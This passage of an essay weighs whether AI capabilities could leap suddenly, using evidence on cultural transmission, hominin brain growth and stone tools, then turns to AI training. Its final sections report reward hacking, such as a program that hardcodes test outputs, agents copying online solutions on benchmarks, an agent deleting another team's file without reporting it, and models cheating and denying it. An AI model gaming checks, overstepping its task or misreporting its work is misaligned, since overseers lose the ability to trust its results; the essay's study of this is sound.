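| Chance of copying correctly | Expected number of holders |
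|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 98% | 50 |
| 99% | 100 |

Raising p from 90 to 95 percent doubles how long a skill lasts, which gives more individuals a chance to improve it or combine it with something else. If the scores from the demonstration task were values of p, an invention would last for about 1.1 individuals among chimpanzees and 7.1 among toddlers. These figures are only illustrative, because real learners get far more than three chances.

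Suppose instead that selection favors copying from the start, and raises p by one percentage point per step from 50 percent. The expected number of holders rises from 2 to 10 over the first 40 steps, then to 100 over the next nine. Culture spreads suddenly even though selection favored copying throughout and copying improved at a constant rate. This is a problem for Christiano's contrast between evolution's neglect and a developer's steady attention.

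However, this result depends on how copying improves. Raising accuracy from 98 to 99 percent means eliminating half of the remaining errors, which may be much harder than going from 50 to 51 percent. If each step instead removes a tenth of the remaining errors, the number of holders grows by 11 percent at every step, which is continuous progress in the sense used in this debate. The arithmetic implies acceleration, but a break from the earlier trend requires a further assumption about how easy the last errors are to remove.

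The threshold is sharper if each holder has more than one pupil. With two pupils, each holder produces an average of 2p new holders, a number equivalent to k in a nuclear reactor. When p is 49 percent, a new skill reaches an average of 50 holders before dying out. Above 50 percent it can keep spreading, and at 60 percent more than half of all new skills would never disappear from an unlimited population. With three pupils per holder, the threshold falls to 33 percent. Larger or better-connected groups can therefore cross it without better brains, which fits Gunasekaram and colleagues' suggestion that more movement between groups set the genus *Homo* on its separate course.

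Ngo bases his argument on *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012), a computer simulation that he describes as experiments. A simulated population starts with two cultural traits and goes through 5,000 events. In each event, it invents a trait, combines two, modifies one or loses one. Lewis and Laland treat the rate of loss as a stand-in for inaccurate copying. Culture stayed poor or vanished when losses made up more than half of all events, and it became far richer when their share fell from 50 to 40 percent. Loss explained 75 percent of the variation in how cumulative the cultures became and combination explained 30 percent, while inventing wholly new traits made no significant difference.

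In the simulation, three kinds of event add a trait and one removes a trait. If a share r of events are losses, the population gains about 1 − 2r traits per event, which comes to about 1,000 traits over the run when r is 0.4 and none when r is 0.5. The threshold's position follows from this arithmetic, so the simulation can't show how near chimpanzees are to it. Lewis and Laland point out that nobody has measured how faithfully any species copies.

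Other models suggest that high-fidelity social learning is hard to evolve at all. In a simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), populations that already relied on social learning developed cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded about 85 percent, but populations that started with mostly individual learning needed nearly 100 percent. The modellers say they deliberately made social learning difficult. They describe a fitness valley, in which animals that rely partly on learning from others do worse than animals that learn only on their own. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) similarly proposes that selection favours faithful copying only under strict or rare conditions, which could explain why many animals learn socially but so few accumulate culture.

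A fitness valley would help explain why apes went so long without crossing it. It would matter less to AI developers, who can fund a project through years of poor results if they expect a large reward afterwards. But the reward would also arrive late and all at once.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues doubt that a limited ability to copy is what holds other animals back, partly because some culture seems to accumulate without much copying. They cite an experiment in which homing pigeons flew increasingly efficient routes as new birds joined over several generations, although the birds weren't copying know-how from one another. If the bottleneck is something else, such as how often animals innovate or meet strangers, copying fidelity explains less of human success.

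### When did brains grow?

If selection shifted towards intelligence late, as Christiano suggests, the change might be visible in fossil skulls. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) found that the human brain is 238 percent larger than expected for a primate of the same body mass and ancestry. The excess built up over several million years, and faster towards the end.

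In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) asked whether hominin brains grew gradually within each species or in jumps when new species appeared. They used 285 fossil skulls and repeated each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates, body masses, species labels and family trees. Brains grew within species, and the appearance of new species didn't predict growth. The increase was slow in early species such as *Australopithecus africanus* and faster in later ones such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and our own. Püschel and colleagues conclude that a constant pressure on all hominins doesn't fit the record.

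*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) finds a less even pattern. Gingerich grouped skulls from the broad lineage leading to modern humans into 100,000-year periods. Brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, then grew until 1.5 million years ago. Growth paused until 0.7 million years ago, then resumed until about 10,000 years ago. The two analyses disagree about whether growth paused, perhaps because Gingerich follows one broad lineage while Püschel and colleagues separate the species and allow for body size. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) criticises reading the fossils as one steadily changing lineage, a habit it traces to a time when few fossils had been found.

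Both patterns count against the version of the chimp–human gap argument that assumes equal selection pressure throughout. By Gingerich's dates, the first of his two growth phases began more than halfway through the time since the split from chimpanzees. The acceleration is consistent with selection that intensified late, which Christiano's argument requires and Yudkowsky concedes.

Gingerich also estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, almost the same as biologists find for traits in living species. If every change had been an increase, brains would have grown by ten standard deviations in 67 generations, or less than 1,700 years. The actual growth took more than a thousand times as long, so most of the changes must have cancelled out. This suggests that brains could have grown much faster under strong and consistent selection,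 at least for a while, and that they weren't under such selection for most of hominin history.

### What was the pressure for?

Even if selection for larger brains strengthened late, Christiano's argument depends on why those brains were useful. Herrmann and colleagues describe the main hypotheses. The ecological hypothesis is that primates needed intelligence to find seasonal fruit and extract hidden food. The social hypothesis is that they needed it to compete and cooperate within their groups. In support of this, Robin Dunbar found that neocortex size correlates with group size across primate species. The cultural hypothesis is that humans in particular needed brains that could learn what others already knew.

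If food or group politics drove the growth, human technology is largely a by-product and Christiano is right about what selection favoured. If culture drove it, selection favoured something close to what AI developers want, at least during the later stages. The speed of those stages would be better evidence about AI, though there would still be no earlier baseline to compare it with.

Several of these causes could also have reinforced themselves. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) treats social competition and culture as the two main explanations for such fast and biologically demanding change, because each predicts a runaway process. Cleverness becomes more useful as rivals get cleverer. Learning also becomes more useful when there is more knowledge to learn, and the added learning then increases that knowledge. Püschel and colleagues find their accelerating trend consistent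 with such feedback, which resembles Yudkowsky's cascade.

Fossils can't settle which of these happened. A skull shows the brain's volume but hardly anything about its wiring, and Yudkowsky thinks the wiring mattered more. Of the 285 skulls in Püschel and colleagues' data, 184 had no body mass estimate of their own, so the researchers drew one from other specimens. Faster growth might also reflect more inherited variation instead of stronger selection, since the breeder's equation multiplies the two. Palaeontologists have found hardly any fossils from the chimpanzee line, so they can't trace how chimpanzees' ancestors changed over the same period.

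We also can't use brain size to work out when the abilities that matter most here evolved. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that the distinctively human skills for learning from others evolved only after *Homo erectus*. Its brain seems to have developed in childhood more like a chimpanzee's, and its groups left few signs of distinct cultures. If they are right, much of the increase in brain size came before the skills that toddlers now show, and selection must at first have favoured larger brains for some other reason.

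## Did better brains or accumulated culture make the difference, and could AI repeat it?

People who lived 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but no farms, writing or metal tools. Most of the difference between their lives and ours comes from accumulated knowledge. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks something similar explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans. In his view, our ancestors began to advance rapidly when they started passing on what they learned, and AI developers have no comparable gain left to make.

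Pope argues against the "sharp left turn", the AI researcher Nate Soares's name for a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly become general and the methods that kept it under control stop working. Only the sudden change in abilities concerns the pace of progress.

### Learning that dies with the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope distinguishes what an animal's brain learns during its life from how selection changes genes across generations. The brain may make billions of small adjustments over a lifetime, but that learning disappears when the animal dies. Its offspring start again with genes that selection has altered only slightly.

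Culture lets humans keep some of the learning. Parents and neighbours pass on part of what they know, so children start with better material to learn from than their parents had. To estimate how much this matters, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation.

Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000, that leaves about 126,000 updates for each generation of genetic change. Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. He thinks a single brain update probably achieves more than a generation of selection, which would make the real ratio higher.

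On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly as they grew or became more efficient, but this made little difference to the world while each generation's learning was lost. Once learning could accumulate, the huge capacity their brains already had began to make a large difference, so the account doesn't require a sudden improvement in the brain.

To recreate these conditions, an AI developer would have to train millions of small models, delete each one, and use the results only to make slight changes to the next batch's design. Developers instead use most of their computing power to train one large model, because that works better. Pope doubts that all of OpenAI's tuning of GPT-4's design used as much computing power as the final training run. He also mentions a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation for an inner learning process as for the outer one. Other researchers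 later got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

Pope concedes that developers also train each new model from scratch, and so discard the computation that went into the old one. But each leading model uses much more computing power than the last, which limits the waste. If every model uses g times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 1/(g − 1) times as much as the newest. Recovering every past training run would therefore at most double the resources behind the newest model if g is 2, and add about 11 percent if g is 10, far less than a 100,000-fold gain in either case.

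He therefore thinks forecasters should stop citing human evolution when they estimate how fast AI will develop. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because "insane space clowns" fitted landmines as hubcaps, which gives other car makers no evidence about their own fuel tanks.

### What stone tools show about timing

If Pope is right, human technology should have changed pace once culture began to accumulate. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, looked for this change by counting the steps in ancient toolmaking. Their data covered 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites (ScienceAlert, *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*). To set a baseline for what toolmakers can manage without cumulative culture, they examined tools made by other primates and by inexperienced humans, as well as stones flaked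 at random. The baseline ran from one to six steps (Arizona State University, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024).

| Period | Steps in a toolmaking sequence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The longest sequence grew by three steps over the 1.2 million years of the middle period, then by 11 over the last 600,000 years, which is roughly seven times as fast. This figure may overstate the change, since archaeologists tend to find more sites from recent periods, and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complicated tool.

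Steps in toolmaking differ from brain updates, so these figures can't directly refute Pope's ratio. But the ratio fits the early record badly. At 100,000 times the speed of genes, one generation of culture would bring as much change as 2 million years of genetic evolution. Some 30,000 of Pope's 20-year generations have passed since toolmaking clearly exceeded the baseline, and people have farmed for only about the last 600. For most of that time, culture must have kept far less than one part in 10,000, or what it kept must have added little to what people already knew.

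Other evidence suggests a drawn-out rise. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) dated 103 cultural traits, from simple stone tools to sea travel, and worked with outside experts to judge what kind of teaching each one required. Learners could pick up the oldest traits by watching and repeating. Demonstration combined with explanation became the main method about 300,000 years ago, and the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago looks like a tipping point for modern language. Teaching leaves no remains, so these conclusions rest on judgements about what a learner would have needed. Colagè and d'Errico checked whether traits that preserve poorly only seem to appear late, and found no significant sign of this.

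*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because fixing a stone blade to a handle is hard to learn by watching. Other important discoveries are much older. Phelan (2026), in *Humans Were Using Fire Long Before Scientists Thought Possible, Study Says*, reports evidence from a South African cave that *Homo erectus* used fire between 1.79 and 1.07 million years ago.

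Some archaeologists suspect that people were passing on toolmaking knowledge long before it became complex. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African record of simple flaked tools long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the skill. But we would also expect an unbroken record if individuals could easily reinvent the technique. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* makes a related objection, that the difficulty of early toolmaking doesn't prove people copied the know-how.

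It is also hard to separate the effects of culture and brains cleanly in the archaeological record. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes how each could have promoted the other. Better tools gave access to richer food, which could support a larger brain with a smaller gut, and a larger brain made more complicated foraging possible. *Homo erectus* also had a bone projection that steadies the hand under heavy loads by 1.42 million years ago, about 300,000 years after the first known handaxes. Key can't tell whether the projection made handaxes practical or handaxe use favoured the projection. By Gingerich's dates, brains resumed growing about 700,000 years ago, shortly before toolmaking became much more complex.

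So culture explains the fastest part of the human rise, when brains hardly changed, but it may not be the only cause of the earlier part. The whole rise was sudden compared with the history of animals, though it took many human lifetimes.

### Was animal learning really lost?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, challenges Pope's starting point in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (Kulveit, 2023). He notes that animals have many ways to pass on information besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through chemical signals before birth, and beavers leave dams for later generations. These channels are so useful that evolution has produced them repeatedly. He thinks it would be surprising if an enormous gain from passing on more information had gone unused for so long.

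Some animals even improve on what earlier generations learned. Wildlife managers moved bighorn sheep to areas where earlier herds had died out, and at first the sheep didn't migrate. Over several generations, their seasonal migrations lengthened and they got better at reaching fresh grazing higher up, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*.

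Kulveit's main example of a channel that evolution did produce is the mirror neuron, a brain cell that fires both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. About 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex do this, which he takes as a sign that monkeys can already receive a lot of information by watching. This is weaker evidence than the sheep example, because a neuron that responds to an action doesn't necessarily enable the animal to reproduce a technique, and even chimpanzees copy techniques slowly.

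Still, his objection shows a problem in Pope's arithmetic. If a generation of learning contains 1.26 billion updates, culture should match the speed of genes when animals preserve just one of them. A chimpanzee that learns to crack nuts from its mother surely preserves more than that. Yet chimpanzees still crack nuts much as they did thousands of years ago, because relearning the same skill every generation adds nothing new. How much animals pass on matters less than whether they gain new knowledge faster than they lose old knowledge. A commenter on Kulveit's post similarly describes the human transition as the point when transmission overcame the losses from death.

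This correction saves part of Pope's account but makes it less reassuring, because it brings back a threshold like the one in Lewis and Laland's simulation.

Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution. Ideas began to spread between brains, vary and compete, in effect starting a second evolutionary search that ran faster than the genetic one and could find large advantages such as language and specialised trades. He distinguishes this from an increase in how much information each generation could pass to the next by imagining a world in which repeating an exact string of 128 bits lets an ancestor cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. Our ancestors might have had ample capacity to pass the string on but never found it. In that case, progress would be much more abrupt than if it depended on gradually increasing the capacity.

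Kulveit also warns against working backwards from modern humans, whose genes have had roughly ten thousand generations to adapt to life with culture. Toddlers copied much better than chimpanzees in Herrmann and colleagues' tests, but this may show how culture changed human brains rather than what started culture. He compares this to dogs. Chihuahuas differ greatly from wolves, but nobody would infer that the ancestors of chihuahuas had a hidden surplus of harmlessness.

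None of this proves that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. Kulveit claims only that we don't understand the human transition well enough to rule out the comparison, though he thinks a true counterpart to culture would make such a jump more likely.

### Does knowing the cause make the leap irrelevant?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Pope's rule that a leap with a known, evolution-specific cause has no bearing on AI. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (Mowshowitz, 2023), he imagines that civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains throughout. He argues that people would surely treat this as evidence that AI will improve steadily, so the leap that did happen must be some evidence that it won't.

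Pope replied in a comment that the human leap was almost certain whether or not optimisation processes generally tend to leap, because culture made use of so much learning that had previously gone unused. If he is right, the leap isn't evidence for or against such a tendency.

Mowshowitz is right that the human leap must be some evidence of a general tendency, and Pope may be right that it is hardly any. Suppose the leap had a 99 percent chance of happening if there is a general tendency, and a 95 percent chance if there isn't. Then the leap raises the odds of a general tendency by only 4 percent, since 0.99/0.95 is about 1.04. A slow rise would have cut those odds by a factor of five, since 0.01/0.05 is 0.2. But someone who shares Kulveit's doubts and replaces the 95 percent with 50 percent should roughly double the odds after seeing the leap.

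Mowshowitz's second objection concerns two ways Pope accepts that AI could still take off quickly. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress could speed up sharply once they contribute more than humans do. They could also gather new data for their own training, for example by running biology experiments. To Mowshowitz, the first resembles humans working out how to teach other humans, and the second resembles parents and schools preparing lessons for children. Pope credits these same mechanisms for the rise of humans.

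Pope calls the two mechanisms "vaguely similar" to culture, but doesn't expect either to start a process many orders of magnitude faster than what came before. Mowshowitz asks why not, given that a human-level AI researcher could run quickly and in many copies. Even if AI took over research one role at a time, he expects the whole change to take years at most, whereas industrial civilisation took centuries. Both accept that takeoff could be fast, but they disagree about how abrupt it would be and whether our ancestors' history helps to predict it.

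### Learning without new human data

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope explains only part of how human knowledge grows. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), he lists three ingredients:

- **Generation:** people produce ideas and pass them on.
- **Selection:** they keep the ideas that work or make sense.
- **Open-ended accumulation:** they build further ideas on the ones they kept.

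Pope's argument is mostly about how existing knowledge is passed on. Language models already absorb large amounts of human knowledge, so in that respect they start with culture. But a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can judge their own ideas.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, could also improve in this way, because the rules of chess determine who won. In mathematics, software can check whether a proof is correct. Byrnes thinks the important human advantage is a more flexible kind of judgement that works without an automatic check, in fields like business strategy or philosophy, and that improves with practice. Experiments can't replace this judgement, because someone has to work out which experiments are worth running and what their results mean.

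When he wrote, he thought no public AI model had the full combination to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake while working on a problem, but noticing it didn't correct the model's permanent knowledge.

Byrnes replaces evolution with a story about Ev, an imaginary designer who builds human brains 100,000 years ago, leaves them running, and returns today. Ev stands for AI developers, and human history stands for what AI systems might do unsupervised. Since the brain design stays the same, all the change Ev finds comes from learning that builds on earlier learning. Byrnes adds that this was not a one-time release of stored potential, because Ev would be even more surprised after another 100,000 years.

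The story is a strong argument that such learning can go very far. It is a weaker argument that the learning starts abruptly, because about 88,000 of the story's 100,000 years pass before farming begins. Byrnes himself would bet that AI will acquire the full combination more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* offers a way to connect these arguments through "optimization slack", the room an inner learner has to develop before the outer process corrects it. Evolution left brains a lot of slack, and Ev left even more by going away for 100,000 years. A model that gets human feedback on every answer would have little slack, and one that edits its own training data would have a lot.

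Slack is more useful for asking whether an AI will stay under control than for forecasting how fast AI will progress, because it combines how long a learner goes without correction with how much of its learning is lost, and these can vary separately. A chess program playing millions of games against itself may run for days without human correction, but it loses little of what it learns, because training stores the lessons in its parameters. An animal loses most of what it learns even if its parents watch it constantly. Pope's argument about pace depends on how much learning is lost. A commenter on the post adds that slack doesn't settle the wider dispute, since the pessimists would still worry about an AI that had only a little of it.

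### What would culture among AI systems look like?

One way AI might repeat cultural accumulation is by training models on the output of earlier models, which developers already do. Kulveit notes that a model can pass on something it has learned by generating many examples in ordinary language for developers to train another model on. Whether this adds knowledge depends on how the outputs are selected. Pope, as quoted by Byrnes, says a system must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones.

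Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a filter keeps correct answers three times as often as wrong ones. Then 75 percent of the surviving answers are correct. If a new model learns to match them and developers repeat the process, the share rises to 90 percent and then to 96 percent. If the filter keeps right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share stays at 50 percent however many rounds they run. Real filters also tend to miss the same kinds of mistake each time, so those mistakes survive. This process resembles the accumulation of culture, but most of its gains come early, and it doesn't produce a leap unless the filter suddenly improves or starts working on new problems.

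Lasting memory and shared notes are closer to what Pope describes. Kulveit pointed out in 2023 that a new idea explained to GPT-4 in one chat was lost in the next, whereas a person would have remembered it. Pope's calculation covers the computing power used in training, so it leaves out whatever models work out during use and then lose. A commenter on *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* imagines an AI whose many copies first train without sharing notes and then become able to share them. That would be a fairly close counterpart to the start of culture.

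The size of the gain would depend on how much of the lost learning is new. If a million separate sessions each discovered one useful trick, out of 1,000 that a model can find unaided, together they would almost certainly find all 1,000, each about 1,000 times. Shared notes would remove nearly all of this duplication and give every session every trick, which could be a big improvement. But the total would stay at 1,000 unless knowing some tricks made others possible. And if Christiano is right that developers leave few easy gains unused, the lost learning may never build up as it did in animals.

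AI research by AI systems could have the largest effect, because it would improve the learners as well as what they know. Human culture couldn't do this directly because, as Pope observes, people have never been able to redesign their own brains. The acceleration he expects doesn't require a sudden breakthrough. Suppose human researchers contribute a constant 100 units a year, while AI systems start at 1 unit and double every year. Total output rises from 101 to 132 over the first five years, then to 1,124 over the next five. AI's contribution grows at a steady rate, but the total looks almost flat before it climbs. If faster research also shortened the doubling time, the climb would be steeper.

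## Are AI developers optimising for the abilities that matter?

Christiano's reply to the chimp–human gap argument depends on AI developers optimising for useful abilities all along, which evolution didn't do. Whether they do may depend on whether we look at a single training run or at the company's decisions. Within a training run, gradient descent optimises only the training objective. The company chooses that objective, the data and the design, and decides which products to sell. It may care a great deal about usefulness while each of its training runs optimises something else.

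### Targets that shift

Christiano concedes that targets shift during a training run, much as they did for our ancestors. When a network is learning to predict the next word, engineers often measure its error in bits, where each extra bit means the network gave the correct word half as much probability. Suppose bad grammar adds an average of 0.5 bits per word. Bad arithmetic adds 5 bits to the answer to every sum, but only one word in 1,000 is such an answer, so arithmetic adds an average of just 0.005 bits per word. Training will do little to improve arithmetic while fixing grammar would reduce the error a hundred times as much. Once the network has mastered grammar, arithmetic may be one of the largest errors left, and it can then improve quickly. The total error could fall smoothly, but someone who tested only arithmetic would see scores stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply.

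Christiano thinks nothing like this happens to the machine learning community as a whole. A company whose customers want correct sums can add worked sums to the training data or connect the model to a calculator, instead of waiting for training on next-word prediction to improve the model's arithmetic. The whole field would repeat what happened to apes only if an ability suddenly went from worthless to valuable, or stayed valuable for a long time without anyone pursuing it.

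Developers have changed their training objectives, though. For most of the 2010s, researchers typically trained a system for one task, such as labelling photographs. Next-word prediction then became the main objective for the most capable systems, and from 2024 developers added large amounts of training on problems with checkable answers. Christiano could fairly reply that these were new methods for reaching the same goal. But each change gave neglected abilities a chance to improve quickly, so a constant goal doesn't by itself guarantee smooth progress.

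### What developers might miss

Ngo doubts that developers will avoid long oversights. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he points out that researchers can ignore a powerful idea for years because nobody thinks of it or the academic mainstream dismisses it. His example is the reception of *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks can't compute certain functions. Many researchers took this as a reason to dismiss neural networks in general, although networks with more layers can compute those functions. All the leading language models are now neural networks.

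Ngo also suspects that we would not have predicted how much cultural learning could do for chimpanzees if we had never seen an example of it. AI researchers have humans as an example, but he thinks they have made little progress in understanding how human intelligence works, so they could still miss something important.

AI Impacts' search for technological jumps suggests that such oversights rarely matter much, because important measures seldom jump even when a field discovers a big idea late. Ngo replies that AI differs from most technologies because people design modern systems only at a high level and leave the details to an optimiser, so progress depends directly on computing power as well as on ideas. If computing power and ideas are substitutes, steady growth in computing power smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas, but if they are complements, a late idea causes a bigger jump.

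Suppose a system's performance is C^0.3, where C is computing power, until someone finds an idea that raises the exponent to 0.5. When C is 100, the idea lifts performance from about 4 to 10. When C is 10,000, it lifts performance from about 16 to 100. If computing power grows fourfold a year, the early discovery equals about 2.2 years of progress at the old rate, and the late one about 4.4 years. A delay of a little over three years therefore doubles the jump. If ideas and computing power are substitutes, delay makes the jump smaller. For example, if performance is simply C plus the value of the ideas, an idea worth 10 units raises performance by a tenth when C is 100 and by a thousandth when C is 10,000.

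Ngo's best guess, which he calls very uncertain, is that computing power and ideas used to be substitutes, because programs relied heavily on knowledge of a particular field. He thinks they may have become complements as researchers turned to general methods that make use of more computing power. If so, he would compare AI with fields in which an essential resource became exponentially cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing, rather than with technology in general.

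His last objection matters most for the comparison with evolution. Even developers who know which abilities they want may be unable to specify them to the training process, because good feedback is too hard to provide or the right training environment is too hard to build. He calls this problem capabilities misspecification. Developers might then train on whichever tasks are easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over to other work, as he thinks they did with GPT-3. In that case, intending to build something useful does little to prevent a leap. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* similarly suggests that nobody may have a true measure of intelligence to optimise until there are much better theories of it.

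Christiano answers that such problems haven't affected the field as a whole so far. Ngo finds this plausible, but says the same is true of the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, which many researchers expect to become more serious as systems become more general.

Ngo sees only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AI systems. That is a very demanding claim, since a single long oversight would make it false. An oversight would also cause a leap only if the missing idea could do a lot as soon as someone found it. Multi-layer networks, for example, needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1969. So the remaining 70 percent isn't a forecast of sudden takeoff, and Ngo says that writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting one. He also grants that, even with a big oversight, a system's economic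 value could rise fairly smoothly if people filled its gaps.

### What training rewards

Developers publish few details of how they trained the leading models of 2025 and 2026, but the main stages are well known. Training begins with next-word prediction on a huge amount of text. This gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't make it a good assistant. It may answer a question with a list of more questions, because text on the web sometimes continues that way.

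Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can score attempts by checking the final answer or running tests. A simple version of the method weights each attempt by its score minus the average score. Suppose a model attempts a programming problem eight times and passes the tests twice. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Now suppose one of the two passing programs solves the problem, while the other only checks for the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Both get a weight of 0.75, so training makes both approaches more likely.

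Software can't check whether an essay is good or advice is wise, so people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. If this model gives the two answers scores of a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so a one-point lead means a 73 percent chance. The main model then learns to produce answers that score well. Developers also have AI systems judge answers, often against written criteria. In both cases, the main model learns to satisfy judgments that are usually made before anyone can see whether the advice worked.

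NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers who use reinforcement learning must design tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking, in which a model converges on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. The same problem affects the benchmarks developers use to compare finished models. On SWE-bench Verified, agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, must fix real bugs from the history of open-source software. Newer versions of the software already contain the fixes, so an agent can look one up instead of working it out. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded by using a solution it had found online, and one such case for OpenAI's o3. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would count all four as successes.

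### From more code to more software

Programming is a good place to compare proxies with usefulness because each stage of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared developers who took up AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. They used data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The table shows the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work on their own.

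| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Even a release is only a proxy, because people may not want the software. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of them. They can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or hard to find. Their data also leave out software that companies build for internal use.

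They attribute the pattern to weak links, the steps in a process that limit the whole. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort at the later stages, both starting at 1. A simple one-stage version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent matches their estimate of how poorly one input substitutes for the other. If H stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21 percent, and increasing A without limit raises it by only 26 percent.

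This complicates the argument that people smooth AI's progress by filling in its gaps. People make a partly capable system useful, but they also limit its value, and unused coding ability builds up. Once code is plentiful in this model, doubling H doubles output. Usefulness could therefore jump if a new system took over reviewing and releasing code all at once, but would rise more evenly if AI took over those jobs gradually. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can resolve such bottlenecks as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

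Companies can also choose a proxy as their own target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Such a target gives engineers a reason to split the same work into smaller pull requests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

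He and colleagues followed 802 developers and found that monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which counts against the idea that developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests. By comparing developers with their own earlier output and with their coworkers' output in the same month, the researchers attributed roughly a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time, so the researchers can't say how much of it AI caused.

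Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, although the number of reversals per developer grew. But people checked the work less closely. Human reviewers commented on about 21 percent of pull requests, down from about 39 percent, while automated review expanded. Faults that nobody notices don't lead to reversals, and He and colleagues say their checks don't show how much the added code was worth. Still, it's hard to explain a doubling, with larger changes and no higher share of reversals, as mere gaming of the target.

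### When agents cheat

Agents sometimes improve a score without doing the work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

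| Model | Runs with cheating (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

These estimates are imprecise; the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents natural opportunities to skip checks or tamper with the scoring, found rates from 0 to 13.9 percent among 13 earlier models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. Most of them didn't admit it when asked.

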